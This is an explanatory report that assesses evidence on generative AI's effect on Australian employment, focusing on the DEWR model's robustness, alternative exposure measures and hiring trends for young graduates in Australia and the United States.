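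Multiplying Δβ (−0.001418) by the 13 quarters since ChatGPT's release gives −0.0184, a total shortfall of about 1.8%. The same calculation for the ends of the confidence interval gives a shortfall of about 0.3% to 3.4%, so the data are consistent with a shortfall nearly twice as large as the estimate or one too small to matter.

Adding βshift takes the total from −1.8% to −2.0%, which matches the department's figure of "about 2%". The department read the small βshift as a sign that any response had been gradual. But the interval for βshift runs from a sudden drop of 1.8% to a sudden gain of 1.5%, so the estimate provides little evidence of whether there was a one-off change. The range of −3.4% to −0.3% does not include the uncertainty in βshift.

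### Why 2% lower doesn't mean 2% fewer jobs

The shortfall is the gap between actual employment and what employment would have been if the earlier relationship had continued. For example, an occupation with 10,000 workers in November 2022 might have been on course to reach 10,800 by February 2026. If it ended up 1.8% below that figure, it would have about 10,600 workers, adding 600 jobs instead of 800.

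The size of the shortfall depends on the occupation's exposure. The table below applies the estimate to several occupations, using 0.15 as the standard deviation and ignoring βshift. The department did not publish these figures.

| Occupation | JSA score | Standard deviations from average | Implied difference by February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard operators | 0.81 | +3.1 | −5.5% |
| General clerks | 0.71 | +2.4 | −4.3% |
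| Programmers | 0.63 | +1.9 | −3.4% |
| Accountants | 0.54 | +1.3 | −2.3% |
| Solicitors | 0.34 | −0.1 | +0.1% |
| Electricians | 0.16 | −1.3 | +2.4% |
| Domestic cleaners | 0.10 | −1.7 | +3.1% |

These estimates are points on a line fitted to all 355 occupations, and the line can be far off for any one of them. The number of programmers rose by 25% over the period, which doesn't suggest a shortfall. The model also assumes that each extra standard deviation of exposure has the same proportional effect. If AI had reduced employment only in the few occupations that score above 0.7, the model would still spread the effect along the whole scale and wrongly imply that AI had reduced the employment of accountants.

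The model measures each occupation against the others, so an occupation with average exposure has an implied difference of zero whatever effect AI has had on it. The quarter effects would absorb any loss that hit every occupation equally. The positive figure for cleaners therefore does not mean that AI created cleaning jobs, and multiplying 2% by the number of workers in Australia does not give the number of jobs lost to AI.

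### Did the effect grow over time?

The core model assumes that employment in more exposed occupations fell relative to less exposed ones at a steady rate from early 2023. To check this, DEWR ran a second version, an event study, with a separate coefficient for each quarter. Each coefficient shows how the relationship between exposure and employment in that quarter differed from that in November 2022. These are total differences, so they don't need to be multiplied. A coefficient of −0.01 means that employment in an occupation one standard deviation above average exposure was about 1% lower than if the relationship had not changed.

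Only one of the 31 quarters before November 2022 differed significantly from that quarter, and it fell during the COVID-19 restrictions. Of the 13 quarters afterwards, six had significantly negative coefficients. At the 5% level, chance alone would produce one or two significant results in 31 quarters and probably none or one in 13. Six is well above that, but the quarters are not independent tests, because an occupation's employment usually changes little from one quarter to the next and all the coefficients share the same reference quarter.

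The coefficient for February 2026 was −0.017, or a shortfall of about 1.7%, close to the core model's result. This agreement is only mildly reassuring because both versions use the same data and exposure scores. The event study's estimates fluctuate, with no clear start to the decline, but they were consistently negative for at least the last year of data. That pattern fits gradual adoption of AI, but also any other slow change that hurt exposed occupations.

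The event study compares every other quarter with November 2022 alone, so anything unusual about that quarter could distort the estimates. The department also used figures that were not seasonally adjusted. The quarter effects remove seasonal patterns that all occupations share, but not those specific to some occupations, such as extra Christmas hiring in shops. If exposed occupations have their own seasonal pattern, comparing February 2026 with November 2022 could mislead. However, the estimates were negative across a full year, so seasonal patterns are unlikely to explain the whole result.

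### What must be true for this to be an effect of AI?

The department had to assume that, without generative AI, the earlier relationship between exposure and employment growth would have continued. It called this assumption "parallel trends conditional upon exposure", described it as strong, and did not expect it to hold perfectly. The assumption would fail if, after ChatGPT's release, something other than generative AI began to slow employment growth in exposed occupations or raise it in less exposed ones.

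For example, suppose higher interest rates reduced growth by 0.1 percentage points a quarter for each standard deviation of exposure, perhaps because office employers cut back more than care providers. Δβ would then be −0.001, about 70% of the actual estimate, even if no firm had used AI. The quarter effects would not correct for this, because they remove only what affects every occupation equally.

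Something like this seems to have happened in American data. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) used unemployment insurance records to estimate the risk of unemployment in 22 broad groups of occupations. The risk began rising in exposed groups in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release in November. When the researchers treated the release as the start of AI's influence and ignored interest rates, they found a large and highly significant effect. Once they allowed for exposed groups responding differently to interest rates, the effect was no longer significant.

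The same explanation is less convincing in Australia, where DEWR's event study shows no sustained weakening before ChatGPT's release and the negative estimates are clearest in the latest quarters. The result also held when DEWR controlled for how each occupation had responded to past changes in unemployment. But interest rates can take years to affect hiring, and occupations may not have responded to this rise in rates as they did to earlier downturns.

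Working from home is another possible cause. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) point out that it has spread through largely the same occupations as those exposed to AI. Rankings of occupations by exposure to AI and by scope for working from home have a correlation of 0.77. They studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. When they considered the two factors separately, each predicted a fall in the share of new hires going to junior workers. When they considered them together, the effect of working from home remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

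Lambert and Schindler studied the balance between junior and senior hiring, not total employment, so their finding does not overturn DEWR's. Working from home spread rapidly in 2020, so a steady effect on employment would have begun to appear before ChatGPT was released. It could distort Δβ much only if that effect grew after 2022, which may have happened if firms needed time to discover which jobs suffered from less supervision. DEWR listed working from home among the trends that could distort its model's results but did not test for it. Major (2026) gives the same warning about exposure scores in a Reserve Bank note, *Monitoring Early Effects of AI on the Labour Market*.

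Other trends could hide an effect of AI. If demand for software had surged for unrelated reasons, for example, the extra programmers would have raised employment in exposed occupations. Because of such trends, the true effect could be larger or smaller than the estimate.

### Why flat earlier trends are not enough

The near-zero βpre supports the assumption that exposed occupations would have kept pace with less exposed ones without AI. But the department's reading also requires different occupations to respond in the same way to the same amount of exposure. *Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment* (Callaway, Goodman-Bacon and Sant'Anna, 2021) calls this "strong" parallel trends in its study of comparisons between groups that receive different doses of a treatment, as DEWR's occupations do.

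Suppose AI can do half the work of both programmers and clerks, so the two jobs are equally exposed. Cheaper software might bring in so many new orders that firms hire more programmers, while cheaper filing brings in no extra work and firms need fewer clerks. If occupations with different exposure scores also differ in how much demand grows when their work gets cheaper, the model mixes the effect of higher exposure with the effect of that difference, and it can't show what would happen to electricians if their work became as exposed as accountants'.

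Data from before ChatGPT cannot show whether programmers and clerks respond to AI in the same way. Callaway and colleagues explain that tests of earlier trends show only how groups behaved without the treatment, not how they would respond to it. A flat trend before 2022 does make it less likely that interest rates or a long decline in clerical work explain the results.

### Why the result says nothing directly about women or graduates

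Each observation in the model is one occupation in one quarter. The equation does not include workers' sex, education or age, so a receptionist's job counts the same whether a woman or a man holds it. The model could show a shortfall in receptionist jobs, but not who missed out on them.

If AI affected men and women in the same occupation equally, the estimate would imply a shortfall roughly 0.5 percentage points larger for women than for men. On the illustrative averages used earlier, women's jobs score 0.36 and men's 0.32, a difference of about 0.27 standard deviations, and multiplying that by 1.8% gives the 0.5 points. The illustrative scores also give a gap of about the same size between graduates and non-graduates. Both gaps are small and at least as uncertain as the original estimate.

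They could also be wrong in either direction, because the model fits one line to very different occupations. If the weakness is concentrated in clerical jobs, women have probably fared worse than the calculation suggests, and graduates may have fared better.

The model is even less informative about new graduates because it uses the total number of people in an occupation, which can hold steady while employers recruit fewer beginners. If an accounting firm hired no graduates for a year but persuaded enough older accountants to delay retirement, its headcount would not change.

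## How far can that estimate be trusted?

The estimate is a good reason to keep watching exposed occupations, but it is too fragile to establish that AI has slowed their growth. DEWR re-ran its model in 17 other ways. The estimate was clearly negative in 14 of them but statistically significant in only eight, and it was not significant under either alternative measure of exposure.

The table compares each version with the main model, in which growth slowed by 0.14% a quarter for each standard deviation of exposure. A negative result means growth shifted away from exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release.

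| Version of the model | Result | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Negative | 0.018 |
| Felten's exposure scores | Negative, smaller | 0.25 |
| Anthropic's exposure scores | Near zero | 0.95 |
| COVID-19 period left out | Negative, smaller | 0.14 |
| Data from 2010 instead of 2015 | Negative, slightly smaller | 0.019 |
| Effect starts a year later | Negative, larger | 0.0046 |
| Effect starts a year later, COVID-19 left out | Negative, similar | 0.042 |
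| Hours worked instead of employment | Negative, similar | 0.068 |
| Job advertisements instead of employment | Positive | 0.092 |
| Ordinary least squares | Near zero | 0.996 |
| No one-off shift at ChatGPT's release | Negative, similar | 0.057 |
| Larger occupations given more weight | Negative, about 50% larger | 0.019 |
| Most extreme growth rates removed | Negative, similar | 0.026 |
| Control for the business cycle | Negative, similar | 0.017 |
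| No quarter effects | Negative, similar | Below 0.001 |
| Errors linked within quarters only | Same estimate | Below 0.05 |
| Errors linked within occupations only | Same estimate | 0.05 to 0.10 |
| Errors not linked at all | Same estimate | 0.05 to 0.10 |

Whether the estimate itself changes, and why, matters more in this table than the number of passes and failures. A p-value of 0.057 is hardly weaker evidence than one of 0.042, and the last three rows only recalculate the uncertainty around the same estimate.

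### Other measures of exposure

The department tried other exposure scores because JSA's come from one language model's judgements of written job descriptions. If AI were holding back employment in exposed occupations, other reasonable measures of exposure should detect at least some of the effect. Neither alternative did so convincingly. Felten's index, which measures how closely AI relates to the abilities a job requires, gave a smaller negative estimate. Anthropic's scores, which reflect how people use Claude, gave an estimate close to zero.

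The quarter-by-quarter results support the estimate even less. On JSA's scores, exposed occupations had fallen behind by the latest quarters. On Felten's, they were slightly ahead of where they had been in November 2022, and some of the recent gains were statistically significant. On Anthropic's, almost no quarter differed from November 2022.

Felten's negative estimate therefore gives JSA's result little support. It seems to come from a sudden gain in exposed occupations, relative to others, between February and May 2020, when the pandemic shut many restaurants and shops while professionals could often work from home. Suppose exposed occupations gained 4% on the others that May and otherwise grew at the same rate. A straight line fitted to the 32 quarters to November 2022 would rise by about 0.17% a quarter, while one fitted to the next 13 quarters would be flat. The model would then show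 a slowdown of 0.17% a quarter, slightly more than DEWR's main estimate, even though exposed occupations had never grown more slowly than the others.

### Is the result an artefact of JSA's scores?

JSA's scores may happen to rank occupations in a way that matches some other change in the economy, such as the expansion of care work, which scores low. Luck is a less likely explanation. If exposure had no effect and the department had picked the best of three measures, the chance of a p-value as low as 0.018 would be at most 5.4%. But that calculation assumes the 0.018 is correct, and it does not rule out a cause other than AI.

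The alternative measures may also be poor tests. Each lacks scores for about a quarter of the 355 occupations. The missing occupations are about as exposed as the rest on JSA's scores, so leaving them out probably did not bias the results, but it did make the results less precise. DEWR did not publish results using JSA's scores for only the occupations that each measure covers, which would have shown how much the missing ones matter.

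Felten's index does not measure automation specifically. More than half of the original scores in Anthropic's index are zero, including those for almost all manual jobs, so it barely distinguishes between them. JSA rates some manual jobs, such as delivery driver, above average. Programmers rank fourth on Anthropic's index, and their rapid growth may have hidden weakness in other high-scoring occupations.

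If these scores are an inaccurate measure of which Australian jobs AI can automate, the estimate could miss a real effect. Random errors give low scores to some occupations that AI has affected and high scores to some that it hasn't, which tends to move the estimate towards zero.

The department preferred JSA's scores because they use Australian job descriptions, focus on automation and are not tied to one company's product. These reasons are sound and don't depend on the result. But the department also warned against treating a measure as valid because it produces a significant estimate. If JSA's scores had shown no slowdown and Felten's had shown one, it would have been just as easy to explain why Felten's were better.

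JSA's and Felten's results could also both be right. JSA's scores are highest for clerical work, while Felten's index puts more weight on professional work, so a slowdown confined to clerical jobs would show up more clearly on JSA's scores. Such a slowdown would support concern about the women who hold most of those jobs, but not the claim that graduates are losing professional work to AI. But Anthropic's measure, which also ranks call centre workers and keyboard operators near the top, shows no slowdown.

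Better data may not settle which measure is right. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) describes an index built from seven language models' ratings of 18,796 combinations of occupation and task. The index differed most from the leading 2023 benchmark in how much it counted tasks that AI could do only with software nobody had built yet. The paper calls that weighting "a choice that no data can settle". Kolko makes a similar point in Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*, noting that many occupations rank differently on exposure and on actual use.

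Agreement between several imperfect measures is therefore more persuasive than a strong result from one. EIG's *AI and Jobs* (2025), an American study, found similar results with each of five measures. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, instead combined five measures by putting them on a common scale and averaging them. DEWR said it would be more confident that AI was weighing on employment if later updates found a significant slowdown on the alternative measures too.

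### Does the pandemic explain it?

The main model compares the years since ChatGPT with an earlier period that includes lockdowns and a hiring boom. The department removed the data between February 2020 and November 2022 to check whether these events had distorted the comparison. The estimate shrank and its p-value rose to 0.14.

This weakens the estimate but does not reverse it. Exposed occupations still lost ground after ChatGPT's release (p = 0.032) and still had no significant trend before it (p = 0.35), but the department could no longer establish that the two trends differed. Part of the main estimate may come from office jobs holding up unusually well during the pandemic, which would make the later period look worse by comparison.

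Leaving out those years can also make the expansion in health and care services, which began then and has continued, look as if it started after ChatGPT's release. This error should make the slowdown in exposed occupations look larger, so it does not explain why the estimate shrank.

To test whether employers had needed time to respond, the department also left out the first year after ChatGPT's release. This produced the lowest p-value of any timing test, 0.0046. When the department removed the pandemic years as well, the estimate was about the same size as in the main model and still significant. But the quarter-by-quarter results had already shown that the weakness came late, so leaving out the early quarters was bound to make the estimate more negative. The test is therefore not separate evidence that AI was responsible.

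The control for the business cycle is less reassuring than its p-value of 0.017 suggests. It relies on how each occupation responded to changes in unemployment before ChatGPT was released. The largest swing in unemployment between 2015 and 2022 came from the pandemic, when health restrictions largely determined which jobs disappeared. An occupation's response to a lockdown may be a poor guide to its response to higher interest rates.

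### Why is the result for job advertisements positive?

Job advertisements fell further in the most-exposed occupations than in the least-exposed, but the model's estimate for the most-exposed is positive because it measures a change in trend. Their advertisements were already growing more slowly before ChatGPT, and the gap widened more slowly afterwards.

Suppose each standard deviation of exposure reduced growth in advertisements by 0.8% a quarter before ChatGPT and by 0.5% afterwards. Over the next 13 quarters, advertisements for an occupation one standard deviation more exposed than average would fall about 6.5% behind those for an average one. If the earlier trend had continued, they would have fallen about 10.4% behind. The model would show an improvement of 0.3% a quarter, even though the gap had kept growing.

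This result counts against the idea that AI is reducing demand for workers, because employers can stop advertising long before they cut staff. But it assumes that the earlier trend is a reasonable guide to what would have happened without AI. The gap in advertisement growth between the most-exposed and least-exposed occupations widened sharply around 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic, and then partly closed. If that widening was temporary, the later improvement may just be a return to normal, and it could hide some weakness caused by AI. The positive estimate is also not statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.092.

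The result for hours worked is much less of a problem, because the estimate was about the same size as the one for employment and narrowly missed statistical significance.

Employers' answers also suggest that any effect on hiring has been small. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *AI has low impact on job vacancies in August* (2026) reports that about 82% of surveyed businesses said AI had not affected their number of vacancies that month. About 4% said it had reduced them, and less than 1% said it had increased them. These are shares of businesses, not vacancies. If the 4% were of average size and each had cut its vacancies by a quarter, total vacancies would be only 1% lower. The survey left out businesses with fewer than five employees and did not cover the effect on existing jobs. Employers may also not know whether AI is why they need fewer people, especially if customers have begun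 doing the work themselves.

### How precise is the estimate?

The estimate is probably less precise than its p-value of 0.018 implies. Survey errors and other disturbances are often linked. An occupation that does unusually well in one quarter will often do so in the next, and a single event can affect many occupations in the same quarter. The main model allowed for both kinds of link. When the department allowed only for links within an occupation, or for no links at all, the p-value rose to between 0.05 and 0.10.

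Allowing for more kinds of linked error made the estimate look more certain, when it would normally make it look less certain. DEWR warned that with so few quarters since ChatGPT's release, the adjustment for linked errors within a quarter may understate the uncertainty and produce false positives. The higher p-values may therefore be more reliable.

The department's resampling test supports the same conclusion. The department re-ran the model 1,000 times to check whether a handful of occupations were driving the result. Each run used a random draw of occupations, in which some appeared more than once and others not at all. A typical draw leaves out more than a third of the occupations. Just over 95% of the draws gave a negative estimate, so the result does not depend on a few unusual jobs. But slightly under 5% gave an estimate of zero or above. The p-values in the table account for extreme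 results in either direction, so the comparable figure is twice that, or just under 0.10.

The main result does not hold under ordinary least squares (OLS), where the p-value is 0.996, but this is weaker evidence against it than its failure under the alternative exposure measures. The OLS version relies on the workaround for zeros that Chen and Roth criticised, and it is unreliable when the errors are uneven. Its margins of error are also wide, so it neither confirms the slowdown nor rules one out.

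The size of occupations may explain part of the difference. OLS treats a 5% fall among a few hundred workers much like a 5% fall among 200,000. The main model gives large occupations more influence because it fits the number of workers instead of its logarithm. When the department gave them even more influence by weighting each occupation by its employment before ChatGPT, the estimate grew by about half. The slowdown therefore seems to be concentrated in large exposed occupations. If so, it matters more for workers than an average across occupations suggests, but the result also reflects fewer occupations than the total of 355 implies.

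### What could a small estimate hide?

The true effect could also be larger than the estimate. Errors in JSA's scores could pull its result towards zero, just as errors in the other measures could. The model could also miss or understate substantial effects of AI in several ways.

The estimate may be small because few employers have adopted AI so far. If firms employing a fifth of an occupation's workers had adopted AI and the rest had carried on as before, a 2% shortfall across the occupation would mean a 10% shortfall among the adopters. The overall effect could then grow considerably as other firms followed. Gross, in *Kookaburras in the Coal Mine?*, gives a reason to doubt this explanation, citing Anthropic's finding that Australia is among the heaviest users of AI per person, especially for work. But people can use AI heavily at work without their employers having reorganised jobs around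 it.

Gains in some occupations may also be offsetting losses in others. If AI caused one occupation to lose 10% of its workers and another, equally exposed and of the same size, to gain 6%, the average change would be a loss of only 2%. Major notes that the occupations most exposed to automation also tend to be the most exposed to augmentation, so exposure could either raise or lower demand for workers. Like Borland and Coelli, the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Technology Investment and AI* (2025) observes that past technologies have generally created at least as much work as they replaced. Even if AI does the same, hiring more programmers would do little for a clerk who has lost a job.

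Finally, the model cannot detect a loss that hits every occupation equally, so Major recommends reading comparisons between occupations together with figures for the whole labour market. The share of Australians in work has barely changed since ChatGPT's release, which doesn't suggest a large hidden loss. A smaller loss could still be hidden, because nobody knows how high employment would have been without AI.

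## Are young graduates finding it harder to get work?

By February 2026, young Australian graduates were not clearly worse off. Their unemployment rate was low by pre-pandemic standards, and a slightly larger share of those in work had degree-level jobs than before ChatGPT's release. But employers advertised fewer graduate positions in 2025 than in 2024, and hiring has weakened most for young people in occupations exposed to AI. In the United States, young workers in exposed jobs have fallen much further behind, though economists disagree about whether AI is the cause.

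### Why new graduates might be hit first

A small fall in the number of people a firm needs can cause a large fall in the number of graduates it hires. Suppose an accounting firm has 100 staff, loses ten a year and replaces them with ten graduates. If AI lets 95 people do the same work, the firm can hire five graduates instead of ten without dismissing anyone. Its graduate intake halves, although its staff falls by only 5%. If the AI then stops improving, the firm will need nine or ten graduates again the following year. A single improvement therefore cuts graduate hiring sharply for one year, while steady improvement could keep it low for much longer.

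The other reason is that new graduates have plenty of codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures, but little tacit knowledge, which comes from practice and mentoring. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) draws this distinction and scores American occupations on both kinds of knowledge. Young people's employment had grown more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, while experienced workers' employment had grown faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. This fits the theory, but the result for codified knowledge was no longer statistically significant after allowing for the share of each occupation's workers who have degrees, so something else about graduate jobs could explain the slower growth.

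AI might also help beginners. Blair Chapman, chief economist of the job site SEEK, suggested that employers may hire more junior staff if AI lets those staff do work that used to require experience, as Shteyman reported in *SEEK data reveals AI boom could create more entry level jobs*. Firms also recruit graduates for the work they may do in later years. In Lambert and Schindler's model of hiring, part of a junior's value to a firm is the chance that they will become a productive senior. A firm that stops recruiting because software can do the junior tasks may run short of experienced people later.

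Some managers seem willing to take that risk. HCAMag's *Is AI reducing early-career roles in HR?* reports that 22% of 110 heads of human resources polled by the research firm Gartner knew of at least one leader in their organisation who had stopped entry-level hiring because of AI. An organisation counts towards the 22% even if only one leader has done so, so the poll is little help in estimating how many jobs are involved.

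### What the department found

DEWR used several measures to check whether graduates aged 20 to 24 were struggling to find work. It compared their unemployment rate, 5.4%, with the rate for older graduates. It also checked how many had degree-level jobs, because a graduate working in a café counts as employed.

| Indicator | Pre-COVID average | November 2022 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young graduates' unemployment rate minus older graduates' | 3.5 points | 1.8 points | 2.7 points |
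| Unemployment rate at ages 15–24 minus the overall rate | 6.7 points | 4.2 points | 5.5 points |
| Employed young graduates in degree-level jobs | 50.4% | 51.1% | 52.2% |

The latest figure for degree-level jobs is for November 2025, and the others are for February 2026.

Both unemployment gaps have widened since November 2022 but are still smaller than before the pandemic, having moved about halfway back to their old averages. The department gave more weight to the pre-pandemic comparison, which is reasonable because November 2022 was the peak of a hiring boom. It also cited earlier Reserve Bank research showing that the gap between youth and overall unemployment tends to widen when the economy slows. An ordinary slowdown could therefore have caused the recent increases, even if AI had no effect.

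The rise in degree-level employment is reassuring, but it amounts to only 11 more people in every 1,000 employed young graduates, and the estimate comes from a sample survey. The measure also responds slowly to a fall in recruitment, because a 24-year-old hired in 2023 still counts in 2025. It combines all professions, so extra hiring of nurses and teachers could offset a decline in accounting.

The same figures show that young graduates are far more likely to work below their qualifications than to be unemployed. Of every 1,000 young graduates in the labour force, about 54 are unemployed, 494 are in degree-level jobs and 452 are in other jobs. The share in degree-level jobs averaged barely half over the decade before COVID-19, so this pattern is not recent.

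The department also found that employment had grown slightly faster among all people aged 20 to 24 than among those aged 25 and over. It acknowledged that this partly reflects strong growth in the young population. The faster growth therefore does not show that a young person's chance of finding a job has improved.

One indicator that did worsen noticeably is the unemployment gap between young graduates and young people without degrees. Graduates normally have lower unemployment, but the gap is now smaller than its typical pre-COVID range. AI would narrow the gap if it replaced book knowledge first, but the gap was about as small in 2018 and 2020, before generative AI could have been responsible. The department also cited the economist Guy Berger's argument that graduates in their mid-20s have usually worked for less time than non-graduates of the same age, which makes them more vulnerable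 in any slowdown. AI will become a more likely explanation if hiring recovers and the gap does not widen again.

### Which young workers do employers hire less often?

The department's survey is too small to follow young people in individual occupations. Gross came closer to doing this by linking three sets of Australian records. The 2021 Census provided people's occupations before ChatGPT's release. Single Touch Payroll, through which employers report wages to the tax office, provided their earnings and job changes up to October 2025. Business records showed which employers reported using AI.

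Gross found no large disruption. Hiring had fallen across the labour market since 2022, and only somewhat more in exposed occupations. For each extra 0.1 points of exposure, the hiring index was 0.91 points lower relative to 2022, so two occupations 0.3 points apart would differ by less than three points. The link with earnings was similarly weak, with 0.83 percentage points less growth since 2022 for each extra 0.1 points of exposure. Even if AI caused all of the difference in earnings, it would have reduced annual earnings growth across the economy by only about 0.03 percentage points.

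The relationship between exposure and hiring was much steeper for younger workers than for older ones. Gross suggested that firms may be recruiting fewer people into exposed junior office jobs before changing the pay or number of existing staff. This is the strongest Australian sign that AI may be affecting young people, and it matches the example of the accounting firm.

It is weaker evidence about graduates, though. Hiring was weakest in clerical occupations such as accounting clerks, payroll clerks, keyboard operators and telemarketers, many of which do not require a degree. Hiring held up better for programmers and web developers, who are also highly exposed. The evidence also relies on occupations recorded in the 2021 Census. Someone who finished a degree in 2024 was probably a student then, perhaps with a job in a shop or bar, so the Census would not show the profession they later tried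 to enter.

Gross also found that among people whose 2022 employer reported using AI, earnings grew more slowly in the more exposed occupations, while among other people they grew faster in those occupations. AI could have caused this difference, but firms that adopt AI early also differ from other firms in many other ways. The comparison also covers only pay, not young people's chances of being hired.

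### SEEK's job advertisements

In September 2026 SEEK reported that early-career openings had grown in occupations where AI mostly helps workers and shrunk in those where it mostly replaces them. Chapman combined millions of SEEK job advertisements with JSA's augmentation and automation scores for knowledge-based occupations, and looked at what share of each occupation's advertisements were aimed at early-career workers.

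That share rose by 3.0 percentage points in 2025 for electronics engineers, who score 76% for augmentation and only 34% for automation. It rose by 2.7 points for civil engineers, according to Gupta (2026), in *The AI jobs debate has a twist*. The share fell by 0.3 points for software programmers, who had the highest automation score of the occupations studied, at 63%. It fell by 0.7 points for human resources professionals, although they score 68% for augmentation and 51% for automation. Advertising and marketing professionals score higher on both measures, and their share rose by 1.2 points.

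Both relationships grew stronger between 2023 and 2025, and SEEK concluded that augmentation was having the larger effect so far. But engineers may have been in demand for reasons unrelated to AI, such as construction projects. SEEK's conclusion also relies on JSA's augmentation scores, which are questionable because they rate wall and floor tilers above solicitors. It isn't entirely clear what the published changes measure, either. HCAMag describes the figure for marketing as a "net positive impact", which sounds like SEEK's estimate of AI's contribution rather than a simple change in the share.

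A larger share of advertisements for beginners doesn't necessarily mean more jobs for them, either. If 10% of an occupation's 1,000 advertisements are for beginners one year, and 12% of 800 are the next, beginner openings fall from 100 to 96. Chapman warned that employers might need fewer workers overall even while hiring a higher proportion of junior staff. This is a real possibility, because advertisements are well below their 2022 level in every exposure group.

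### Graduate advertisements on Indeed

Another job site, Indeed, counted graduate openings directly in an analysis published in April (Indeed Hiring Lab, 2026). Advertisements with "graduate" in the title fell by 14.7% in 2025, the third annual decline in a row, and were 35% below their 2023 peak. In the March quarter of 2026, they were 6.4% higher than a year earlier. Even in 2025, there were about one and a half times as many as in 2019.

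Graduate openings fell faster in occupations highly exposed to AI than in other occupations. The highly exposed occupations' share of graduate advertisements fell from about 40% in 2024 to 36% in 2025. This implies that their openings fell by roughly 23% in a year, compared with about 9% for all other graduate openings. By 2025, openings in the highly exposed occupations had halved from their 2022 peak.

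Indeed Hiring Lab doubted that AI was the main cause, because the fall began in 2023, when few companies were making serious use of the tools. Advertisements for apprenticeships, which mostly lead to jobs with little exposure to AI, also fell by 46% between their 2023 peak and 2025. Differences between states support this view. Graduate advertisements in 2025 were 23% below their 2019 level in Victoria but 70% above it in Queensland, although employers in both states can buy the same AI tools. Indeed thought cuts to government recruitment probably explained Victoria's weakness.

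This argument is stronger for the fall as a whole than for its latest stage. The share of graduate advertisements in highly exposed occupations was about the same in 2023 and 2024, and dropped only in 2025, when more firms were using AI. Indeed Hiring Lab acknowledged that AI may have had a minor effect that year, but noted that advertisements in these occupations had risen again in early 2026.

Advertisement counts are an imperfect measure of entry-level jobs, because one advertisement for a large graduate program may cover dozens of jobs and a search for "graduate" misses ordinary junior positions. The comparisons with 2019 also need care. Indeed reported that graduate advertisements in highly exposed occupations were almost 30% below their 2019 level in 2025, while graduate advertisements overall were 50% above theirs. Both figures can be right only if highly exposed occupations made up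 about 77% of graduate advertisements in 2019, almost twice their share in 2023.

Indeed reported that 0.4% of searches on its site were for graduate jobs in 2025, half the share in 2021, and took this as a sign that graduates were not struggling. People who find work quickly do search less, but the share could also have fallen because graduates moved to other sites, so this is weaker evidence than the unemployment rate.

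### The 19% gap in the United States

The best-known evidence that AI is hurting young workers comes from a study of payroll data from the American company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen published the study in August 2025 and updated it a year later. They tracked between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month, all at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026, and grouped occupations by Eloundou's exposure scores.

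Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the rest. For every 100 young workers each group had at the start, the exposed occupations now had 89 and the others 110. Because 89 is 19% less than 110, Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe young people's employment in the exposed occupations as 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the others. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

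Their 2025 paper reported a 13% decline, which DEWR quoted, but that figure is not comparable with the 19% because it came from a model that adjusted for changes affecting whole firms. On the simpler measure behind the 19%, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it widened by four percentage points over the following year, not six.

Three findings are consistent with an effect of AI. First, the gap came from less hiring, and young workers in exposed jobs did not become more likely to leave or lose them. Second, employment fell most in jobs where people use Claude to automate tasks, and the decline was smaller in each older age group through the early 30s. Young workers' employment showed no similar fall in jobs where people mainly use Claude for help. Third, the gap kept widening long after American interest rates had peaked.

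The economists do not claim to have shown that AI is the cause. They also compared the most-exposed fifth of occupations with the least-exposed fifth at firms with records back to 2018, and checked how far other differences between occupations could explain the gap for workers aged 22 to 25:

| Differences allowed for | Gap in employment growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
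| Working from home | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Adjusting for education makes by far the biggest difference, and with all three adjustments the gap is no longer statistically significant. It is hard to know which figure to prefer. If AI replaces what universities teach, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. But the smaller, adjusted figure is closer to the truth if young graduates are struggling for another reason, such as disrupted study during the pandemic.

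In these results, young people's employment fell in occupations where more than 70% of workers have degrees, but exposure to AI made little difference. The gap between exposed and unexposed jobs was clearer in occupations where fewer than 30% have degrees. This pattern is closer to Gross's finding for Australian clerical jobs than to a collapse in graduate professions.

National surveys show a much smaller gap than ADP's payroll records, which in this sample come mostly from larger firms. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 13 points in the payroll records and 2 points in the American Community Survey, where it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. In a shorter summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) trace the difference between the two sources mainly to education, health care and public administration,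 and partly to revised population weights in the survey.

### Is remote work the real cause?

Lambert and Schindler accept that young people are finding it harder to get work, but think that working from home explains this better than AI does. Beginners need supervision and learn by watching colleagues, and both are harder when people work remotely. If remote work makes juniors more costly to train and slower to become seniors, firms will prefer people who already know the job.

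They used online résumés to classify each new hire by seniority. The share of hires going to juniors fell to 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level in all four countries they studied, including Australia. Remote work had a larger estimated effect on this share than AI when they tested the two together. By 2025, the estimated effect of remote work was large enough to shift about one in every 20 hires of financial analysts from junior to senior, compared with construction carpenters, who can rarely work remotely.

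Remote work is easier to measure than exposure to AI, which may have skewed Lambert and Schindler's result. They based their remote-work scores on how often employers had offered it, while their main AI scores were estimates of what language models could do. When two causes overlap, a statistical model can wrongly attribute the effect of one to whichever is measured better. They tested this possibility with simulations and concluded that the AI scores would have to be implausibly inaccurate to produce their result. They also compared firms with similar exposure to remote work and AI, and found that those which had offered remote work in 2021–22 later shifted further towards experienced hires. They had no equivalent record of which firms had adopted AI.

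Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied much the same method to the ADP records but found that exposure to AI still predicted a fall in junior hiring after they allowed for remote work. The results could differ because they defined juniors by age instead of job level, or because payroll records cover different people from online résumés. They also found slower growth for young workers in exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, and remote work can't readily explain that.

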